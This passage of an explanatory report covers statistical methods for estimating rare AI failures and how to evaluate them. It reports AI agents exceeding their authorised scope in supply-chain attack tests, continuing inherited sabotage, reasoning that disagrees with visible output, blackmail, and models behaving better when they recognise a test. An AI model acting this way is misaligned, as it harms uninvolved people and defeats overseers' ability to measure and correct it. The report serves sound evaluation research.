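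The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The errors were this large partly because the researchers mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is often tiny. Forecasts of how many prompts exceed a danger level were off by only a factor of six or seven on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by a factor of at least 2,000 on the same task.

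An underestimate is the more dangerous error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The tail fit underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment with complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, three out of four times the tail fit correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

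Each line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can badly skew the forecast. The set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. And if one prompt in a million works by some trick that no prompt in the test set uses, the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

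The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers suggest drawing test prompts from records of past use or a small trial release, but deployment prompts change as attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Their own prompts came from a model asked to write dangerous requests, so even a perfect forecast would apply only to such requests.

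### Importance sampling

Another way to study a rare failure, called importance sampling, is to sample from an altered model that fails often and then give each failure less weight. If the original model writes a reply *y* with probability *P*(*y*) and the altered model writes it with probability *Q*(*y*), each failure counts as *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) of a failure. The sum of these weights divided by the number of samples estimates the original failure rate. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

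Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time, with each harmful reply 5,000 times as likely as before. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 500 failures, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original model would contain no failures nine times out of ten.

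Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make the altered model by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the original model's internal activations to push it towards unsafe replies. To keep the weights moderate, they blend the altered model's word choices with those of the original, or switch back to the original after the first part of a reply. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting would.

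Their direct counts show that one reply per prompt is a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% drew at least one. Agreement with these counts only loosely confirms the researchers' method when failures are rare, because 10,000 replies contain about one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

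*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses even rarer events. The method retrains the model's weights in small steps to make the target event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training needs no examples of the event, only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal might reward any deletion command.

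Most of their tests estimate how often a small model's output contains a particular token (a word or word fragment). They chose this simple event because they could calculate its true probability accurately without the roughly 100 billion runs that a one-in-a-billion event would otherwise require. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. Its precision is still modest, since with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The tests do not show that the method works as well for complex misbehaviour by a large agent.

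In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem, based on the model's internal state, to be heading for a failure.

### Failures that reweighting misses

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose a failure takes two forms, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the altered model produces one form in half its replies and the other in only one in a million. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain only the common form. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error. If the other form does appear once, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 500 times the true rate.

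Yang and colleagues express the risk in a formula. Let *s* be the share of the altered model's outputs that are failures, and let *D* measure how far its mix of failures differs from the original model's mix. With *N* samples, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true probability is

((1 − *s*) + *D*) / (*sN*)

Making failures more common helps by raising *s*, but if the alteration favours a few kinds of failure over the rest, *D* can grow without limit and cancel the gain. Evaluators cannot reliably measure *D* from the samples, because the failures that contribute most to it are those the altered model rarely produces.

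Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed such misses in code written by the open model Qwen3-8B. Their method, ALE, starts with versions of a model from before and after safety training. It reverses the change that training made to the probability of each next token, then continues in the same direction until failures are common. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise in a roughly straight line as this happens. The researchers measure the rate and slope at one point where failures are common, then extend the line back to estimate the failure rates of the safer models.

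Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000. The researchers also reweighted the same samples by importance sampling. In one coding task, the amplified model produced none of the failing programs that the target model wrote in the direct count. The reweighted estimate was about 1% of the directly measured rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times that rate. In another task, reweighting overestimated the rate 11-fold.

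Extrapolation was usually less accurate than reweighting when the amplified samples included nearly all the relevant kinds of failure, and it overestimated one rate fivefold. An auditor who has only the amplified samples cannot tell whether they are this complete, since the researchers measured the overlap using the large-scale direct counts that the method is supposed to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is still a useful warning. ALE also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside evaluators of a commercial system usually lack, and its evidence comes from one small model and short pieces of code.

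### Random prompts and random replies

In real use, both the prompt and the reply vary. Angell et al., Yang et al. and Reichherzer et al. mostly hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a failure. This gives a failure rate conditional on one exact prompt. To estimate prevalence, an evaluator would have to average these rates over prompts from real use. The average would require many prompts, because Angell et al. found that innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

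Other researchers vary the prompt and remove the randomness from the reply. An early example, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), studies very small models that always choose the most likely next token. Wu and Hilton generated prompts by drawing each token independently, for instance from a list of English words, and estimated how often a particular token would come next. They used about 4 billion runs to determine the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

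Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling over prompts with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. Activation extrapolation can therefore give an estimate even when nobody can find a prompt that triggers the event. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) replaces one of the assumptions behind the extrapolation with step-by-step sampling of the internal values, and reports that the ranking of methods depends on how one counts the resources each method uses.

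*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces RareTrap, which works on commercial models because it needs only prompts and replies. RareTrap turns random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second model. It then breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the event was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. A tenth of the random prompts got replies of 492 tokens or more, a tenth of those reached 1,022, and a tenth of those reached 2,243. In the last group, 23.3% reached 6,000, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts.

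| Source | What varies | Event | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | A small model chooses a particular next token | Importance sampling beats activation extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling |
| Angell and colleagues | Reply to a fixed prompt | The reply is harmful | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting |
| Yang and colleagues | Reply to a fixed prompt | Usually, a particular token appears | Over 800 times as efficient for events below 1 in 10 million |
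| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Prompt | The reply is extremely long or repetitive | A new surrogate can change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reply to a fixed prompt | Generated code has a particular flaw | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of direct counts |

The effect of the surrogate matters most for estimating prevalence. Nemotron Nano 9B, an open model from Nvidia, produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for only 0.93% of prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Both estimates can be correct because they describe different sets of prompts. Neither set resembles what people type into a chatbot, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap presents its results as "controlled reference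 measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A fixed surrogate still lets researchers compare models on the same prompts.

The same limit applies to any precise probability under an invented distribution of prompts. Ordinary safety benchmarks also differ from real use. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that could be used to check this.

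### Sampling real traffic in strata

A developer with access to real conversations can use those instead of invented prompts. In stratified sampling, the developer divides traffic into groups, or strata, and puts measured values of both *f* and *r* into the weighted sum for prevalence. It can sample more heavily from the groups most likely to contain failures and still estimate prevalence, provided that it knows how much traffic each group represents.

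Suppose an automatic filter flags 0.1% of conversations as suspicious. Reviewers read 10,000 flagged conversations and find 20 failures, then read 10,000 unflagged ones and find none.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failures found | Estimated contribution to prevalence | 95% limits on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.1% | 20 in 10,000 | 2 per million | 1.2 to 3.1 per million |
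| Unflagged | 99.9% | 0 in 10,000 | 0 | up to about 300 per million |

The flagged stratum has a failure rate of 0.2% but makes up only 0.1% of traffic, so it adds just 2 failures per million conversations to the overall rate. The unflagged stratum makes up almost all traffic, and by the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to about 300 per million. At 100 million conversations a day, the flagged stratum accounts for about 200 failures and the unflagged stratum for anywhere from none to 30,000. Reading more flagged conversations would make the flagged estimate more precise but would not narrow the much wider range for the unflagged stratum.

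The reviewers could have gotten a better estimate with the same amount of work by reading fewer flagged conversations and more unflagged ones. If they had read 1,000 flagged conversations and 19,000 unflagged ones, again finding no failures among the unflagged, the upper limit for the unflagged stratum would have dropped to about 158 per million. The estimate for the flagged stratum would have been rougher, but that matters little when the stratum contributes so few failures. However, reviewers would need to read about 1.5 million unflagged conversations, and find no failures, to lower the unflagged limit to 2 per million. OpenAI's replays of past conversations face the same kind of detection limit.

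Knowing what share of failures the filter catches would reduce the uncertainty with much less effort. If it catches 90%, the 2 per million in flagged traffic implies a total of about 2.2 per million. But estimating that share requires a representative set of failures, including ones the filter misses. A developer can plant known failures and count how many the filter flags, but the result holds only for failures like those planted. As with importance sampling, an unfamiliar kind of failure can be missing from the sample and still account for most of the true rate.

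Grader errors also matter far more in the large stratum. A grader that wrongly reports a failure in one of every 10,000 unflagged conversations would add about 100 per million to the estimate, 50 times the contribution of all the failures in flagged traffic. Reviewers can remove these false alarms by checking each reported failure by hand. Missed failures are harder to correct, because finding them means rereading conversations that the grader passed.

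## Fixed shared scenarios and held-out variants

Stratified sampling requires real traffic, which few evaluators outside the AI companies have. Most outside evaluators instead write a fixed set of test situations and run each new model through it. These shared scenarios can show that one model fails more often than another in the same situation, but not how often either fails in real use, because the evaluator chose the situations rather than sampling them from real traffic.

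### What freezing a scenario controls

An observed failure rate depends on the test as well as the model, so figures that two companies produced separately are hard to compare. Running both companies' models through one scenario with the same instructions, tools, grader and number of runs removes the differences between the tests.

When an evaluator reports whether a model ever failed, the result depends on the number of attempts. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks, so, as with the rate per conversation, the same model fails more often when *n* is larger. Turn limits also affect scores in tests of agents, because a model that runs out of turns halfway through a harmful plan gets the same score as one that never started.

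OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. To allow comparisons, it reruns some earlier models on the current tests. Less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. A developer that wants a long record of comparable scores has to keep either the old tests or the old models usable.

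Freezing a test doesn't remove the adverse selection that Lynch and colleagues describe. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected. The effect can be large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all jailbreak prompts, independently of each other. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that broke the older model, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on 10%, although the two are equally vulnerable.

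### How Petri and Bloom produce scenarios

Lynch and colleagues ran their simulations with Petri, a tool that has been open source since October 2025. Each run starts from a seed, a written description of a scenario. A model called the auditor works from the seed and plays the people and surroundings. A judge model then scores the transcript for unwanted behaviour.

Runs that start from the same seed can produce different conversations, because the auditor adapts to what the tested model does and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach. Two models given the same seed may therefore end up in rather different situations. A Petri comparison can still hold fixed the procedure that produces those situations: the seed, the auditor, the judge and the turn limit. Replacing the auditor with a stronger model would change the test even if the seeds stayed the same.

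The tool has also changed since its release. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, along with measures to make the tests harder to recognise. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic transferred development to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can adjust each separately. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but scores are comparable across versions only if someone reruns the older models on the new version.

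Version 3.0 also has an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffold the model uses in real deployments. This makes the test more realistic but less controlled. If each company's model runs in its own scaffold, a difference in scores may come from the scaffold. That is fine for someone choosing between two products, but less useful for someone who wants to know which model's training worked better.

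*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a researcher's definition of a behaviour, generates scenarios, and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs in them. Petri, by contrast, needs a scenario to start from. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, the first of Bloom's four stages interprets the definition and any example transcripts, and the second invents scenarios to elicit the behaviour. Bloom is now part of Petri 3.0.

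The first Bloom results covered 16 models and four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, instructed long-horizon sabotage, self-preservation and self-preferential bias (Storyboard18, *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour*). Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separated ordinary models from models deliberately made misaligned. This is good evidence that Bloom can rank models. But the "frequency" it reports is a share of the scenarios it generated, and using a different model in the second stage would produce a different mix of scenarios.

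Outside researchers have compared Petri's model rankings with rankings from public chats. This tests the order of the models but doesn't establish how often they fail.

### AISI's research-sabotage test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used fixed scenario sets in two recent studies of agents. In the first, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), AISI gave four Claude models the role of a research agent inside an AI company and asked each to complete a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios vary in the motivation for the research, its method and whether it would threaten the continued operation of the model doing the work. Model graders read the transcripts, and people reviewed what the graders flagged.

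No model sabotaged the research on its own initiative. The graders reported a few cases, but reviewers attributed all of them to grader error. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% on the sabotage rate, but only for scenarios like these. AISI wrote them to offer opportunities for sabotage, and a company's real mix of tasks might offer fewer or different ones.

In a second test, AISI had another model produce realistic sabotage attempts, then cut them off at various points and presented each fragment to the tested model as its own earlier work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

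The 7% and the zero are compatible because they were measured in different situations. Turning the 7% into a real-world failure rate would require knowing the share of agent runs in which a model inherits half-finished sabotage. AISI describes a plausible way this could happen, with one model taking over a task from another, but also says that models may never meet such contexts in the real world. Models can be compared without knowing that share, and on this set Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos Preview.

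Comparisons with AISI's first round, in November 2025, are weaker because AISI revised and enlarged the scenario set before the April round. Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with some safety research in November, whereas Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused in April. AISI calls this an improvement, and it probably is.

### AISI's supply-chain test

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of an OpenAI model released in September 2026. The model gets a difficult security exercise, such as breaking into a fictional network to read a hidden file. In most scenarios it also gets a summary of earlier work showing that many approaches have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. The tests check whether the model will then attempt a supply-chain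 attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. Here that would mean attacking open-source developers who have no part in the exercise.

AISI based the test on real incidents. It drew most closely on its own incident of July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during a security test, but the researchers also cite cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Instead of replaying these incidents, they had a language model write 100 new scenarios from a prompt that included advice on what tends to elicit the behaviour. The incidents show that something like this situation does arise, at least when companies and institutes test hacking skills, but not how often. The advice in the prompt also made the scenarios more likely to produce failures.

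An internal version of Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the main auditor, ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each. The researchers generally used the highest reasoning setting and turned off OpenAI's classifiers for blocking malicious cyber activity. All tools and outsiders were simulated.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to the more exact figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which ran on fewer scenarios, never tried. The news site describes these as completed attacks, but AISI counts attempts, including those the simulated developer blocked. Some runs ended with the model stuck at a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

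Ten of the 100 scenarios were the ones that had drawn the most out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing, so including them could exaggerate its rate. The effect on the overall rate is small, though. Astra attempted delivery in 26 of the 50 runs on those ten scenarios. If the overall rate of 29.2% covers all 500 planned runs, including these 50, the rate on the other 90 scenarios was still about 27%.

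Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later ran the test on eight models. They also classified the main reason that each model gave in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
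| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be too difficult. An easier CAPTCHA might raise GPT-5.5's rate without changing Opus 5.5's. So even the ranking depends on the scenario's current difficulty, and a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 could score worse even if it were no more willing to attempt the attack.

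The standard software around the models also affected them unequally, even though all three ran under the same conditions. Any question to the operator got the automated reply "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". On the ten hardest scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% of runs it treated the automated reply as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so only Astra received a reply it could take as a yes. A reply saying that no human was available might have lowered Astra's failure rate and would have made no difference to the other two.

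The main reason to doubt Astra's figure is that the model often recognised the simulation. In the later study, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case the test overstates what it would do on the real internet. Souly and colleagues reply that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real, and that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had called real.

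### Changing one detail at a time

Control conditions like those in the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues can also show which detail of a frozen scenario produces the failure.

The instructions in the supply-chain test listed the parts of the network that were in scope but did not mention the public internet. For the ten hardest scenarios, Souly and colleagues added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra's attempts at delivery fell from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). Both sets of runs used the same ten scenarios, so differences in difficulty between scenarios can't explain the drop.

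An estimate of prevalence would therefore have to account for how operators word their instructions. For the same model, the average rate over these ten scenarios would be about 30% if half of operators included such a sentence, and about 13% if nine in ten did. Operators can also benefit from this result without waiting for better training, simply by adding the sentence.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence the model saw instead of the rules. They took the transcript of the July incident at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code, and edited the summary from which the model resumed its work. They made up to 16 additions suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack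 was in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. It kept attacking in every sample even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers drew the additions in random combinations, so the experiment measures the effect of the amount of evidence, and we can learn little from it about any single addition.

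An explicit rule greatly reduced the attacks in both experiments, but for Mythos 5, facts about who would suffer had no effect. A scenario writer who wants to cover real use should therefore vary the rules at least as carefully as the background story. The rates are even worse estimates of prevalence than the 29.2%, because Mythos 5 began each of these runs one step away from an attack it had already prepared.

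### How a known scenario wears out

A scenario becomes less useful as a test if a developer trains on close imitations of it, or if descriptions of it reach later models' training data. Both problems have already come up with the blackmail test. Anthropic gives the second, known as contamination, as one reason for building Bloom. Petri's seed library is public, and Souly and colleagues published the starting material for five of their 100 scenarios. If a later model does much better on those five than on the rest, contamination will be a plausible explanation, though five scenarios are weak evidence.

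A model can also pass because it recognises the type of test, even if it has never seen the scenario. In the supply-chain test, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was being tested for misbehaviour in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

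Some scenarios become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in the material a model reads, because recent models had saturated them. If every model scores close to 100%, the test no longer shows how they differ.

A held-out variant is a version of the scenario that nobody used to develop the test or train the model. If a model passes the familiar version and fails the variant, it learned something about the test that does not carry over. OpenAI applied this idea to its jailbreak set by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. A high overall score on such a set limits how often the model can fail the held-out prompts. Because they are half of the total, their failure rate can be at most twice the overall rate. A model that fails 1% of the whole set fails at most 2% of the held-out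 half.

Capability tests have the same problem. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Evaluators of hacking skill can draw on newly disclosed flaws in this way, but someone has to write the new variants for a test of deception.

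Astra's scores on tests from two organisations show how much results can depend on who writes the scenarios. OpenAI also built a test from a real incident, the July 2026 attack by its own agents on Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. On AISI's scenarios, Astra had the higher rate, at 29.2% to Sol's 6.3%.

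Training could explain the reversal if Astra learned from situations that resemble OpenAI's test more than AISI's. Other possible explanations are differences in the scenarios, differences in what each organisation counts as a failure, and Astra's habit of noticing simulations. OpenAI amended its system card six days after release to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Someone would have to run both models on new variants of both tests to separate these explanations. Until then, neither ranking shows that one model generally stays within its limits better than the other.

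### Ten scenarios and a thousand runs

The number of scenarios usually limits what a test can show much more than the number of runs does. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios 100 times each, and the model fails in 96 runs of one scenario and never in the other nine. The pooled failure rate is then 96 in 1,000, or 9.6%.

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. If we treat the 1,000 runs as independent draws with one common failure rate, it is

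√(0.096 × 0.904 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0093

or 0.9 percentage points. That would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7.8% to 11.4%. But no scenario has a failure rate anywhere near 9.6%. If we treat the scenarios as the sample instead, we have ten observations, one of 96% and nine of 0%. Their standard deviation is 30.4 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 9.6 points, as large as the estimate itself.

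The squared standard error is about a hundred times larger in the second calculation, so the effective sample size for predicting new scenarios is about ten. Adding and subtracting two standard errors makes little sense here, because the lower end would be negative. The share of scenarios that produced failures, one in ten, is more useful. If the ten are a random sample from a larger family, an exact 95% interval for the share of scenarios in that family that produce failures runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

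A general formula shows where the error comes from. With *k* scenarios and *n* runs of each, the variance of the average failure rate is

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*kn*)

where *B* is the variance of the true failure rates between scenarios and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs shrink only the second term. In the example, running each scenario 10,000 times would leave the standard error at about 9.6 points, whereas running 1,000 different scenarios once each would bring it down to about 0.9.

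Someone who cares only about these ten scenarios can ignore the first term. The second gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, because nearly all runs of each scenario had the same result. The figure of 0.9 points therefore understates the uncertainty for new scenarios and overstates it for these ten. The small standard error on a frozen set also makes it useful for comparing models. If a second model fails in 48 runs of the bad scenario and never elsewhere, the 4.8-point difference between the models is about nine times its standard error. The evaluator can be sure that the second model does better on this set, though the entire difference comes from one scenario.

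AISI's supply-chain test ran 100 scenarios five times each, so its estimates are much more precise. The standard error of Astra's 29.2% would be 2 points if all 500 runs were independent, and about 4.5 points if the five runs of each scenario always agreed. Even in the second case, the 23-point gap between Astra and Sol is more than four standard errors, so another 100 scenarios of the same kind would very probably produce the same order. The difference between the 29.2% in September and the 32% in the later study is well within the error.

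AISI has published a tool for each part of the problem. HiBayES fits statistical models that account for the nesting of runs within scenarios, and optstop calculates when an estimate is precise enough to stop running the test. Neither tool can supply scenarios that the evaluator didn't write. And 100 scenarios generated by one language model from one prompt are probably more alike than 100 situations from real use. If so, the true error is larger than any of the errors calculated here.

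### A fixed set with fresh variants

A better design would pair a fixed set of scenarios with fresh variants. The fixed set allows comparison with every earlier model, and the fresh variants show whether an improvement extends beyond familiar scenarios. For the variants to show this, evaluators must draw them by a rule they state in advance. They might list the features that can change, such as the task, the tools, the wording of the rules and the consequences of failure, and choose a value for each at random once the model is final. They must then keep every valid variant, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Dropping those would bring back the selection that inflates failure rates in constructed scenarios.

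Both the new model and an older one should run on both sets, with the same auditor and grader. Otherwise a worse score on the fresh variants might only mean that they are harder. Suppose the failure rates come out like this:

| | Fixed set | Fresh variants |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 36% |
| New model | 2% | 18% |

The older model fails slightly less often on the fresh variants than on the fixed set, so difficulty can't explain why the new model does worse on the fresh variants than on the fixed set. The failure rate fell by 38 percentage points on the fixed set but only 18 on the fresh variants, so less than half of the apparent improvement carried over. With 200 scenarios in each set and one run of each, the 20-point difference would be about 3.5 standard errors.

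Once a fresh variant has been used, evaluators can't rely on it being new, because the developer may have seen it in its records. They can move it to the fixed set or publish it, and draw new variants for the next model. This takes less work than it used to, now that tools such as Bloom can generate scenarios from a definition. Using more than one model to write the scenarios would be wise, because variants that share a style may all look like tests to the model being evaluated. It would then pass both the fixed set and the fresh variants because it recognized them as tests.

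The 18%, like the plain average in *AM-Bench*, gives every combination of features equal weight. To turn it into prevalence, the evaluators would need records of real agent runs showing how often each combination occurs. For the supply-chain failure, they would need to know what share of runs involve a security task, and how many of those get stuck, have an open internet connection and lack an explicit rule about scope.

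The evaluators would also need to know how often the production safeguards stop an attempt, because AISI measured its rates with the classifiers off. A sample of real runs from the same situations, scored by the same grader, would show whether the simulated rates hold outside the simulation. The evaluators would need a separate sample of ordinary traffic to cover failures in situations that the list of features leaves out.

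## Realistic settings and models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the failure rate that evaluators measure may not match the rate in real use. Evaluators call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Researchers have tried to measure how it changes behaviour and to build tests that look more like real use.

### How recognition biases a failure rate

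Suppose a model takes a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real runs to be tests. It fails at rate *t* when it takes the situation for a test and at rate *u* when it takes it for real use. If the situations are otherwise alike, the measured failure rate is *at* + (1 − *a*)*u* and the real one is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*u*. Subtracting gives the bias:

measured rate − real rate = (*a* − *b*) × (*t* − *u*)

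A model might recognise 99% of test runs and mistake 5% of real runs for tests. If it fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise, evaluators will measure a failure rate of about 1%, but the real rate will be 4.8%. If those two failure rates are swapped, evaluators will measure about 5%, but the real rate will be 1.2%. The measured rate is close to *t*, the failure rate when the model suspects a test, because *a*, the share of test runs it recognises, is close to 1.

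A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The comparison doesn't require AI models to have any intent to deceive, since the cars had none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, which suggests that it behaves better when it recognises one.

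A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real and nobody can get hurt. That could account for some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated software developers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that a model may also misbehave to please researchers, by acting out the misbehaviour it thinks they are looking for.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition by adding the same amount to every failure rate.

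### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning it doesn't always change what the model does. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition by asking 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Question wording chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08.

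To measure how often a model brings up testing unprompted, researchers usually have a grader read its reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues describe a case in which this measure and direct questioning gave opposite trends. When AISI asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model suggested this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

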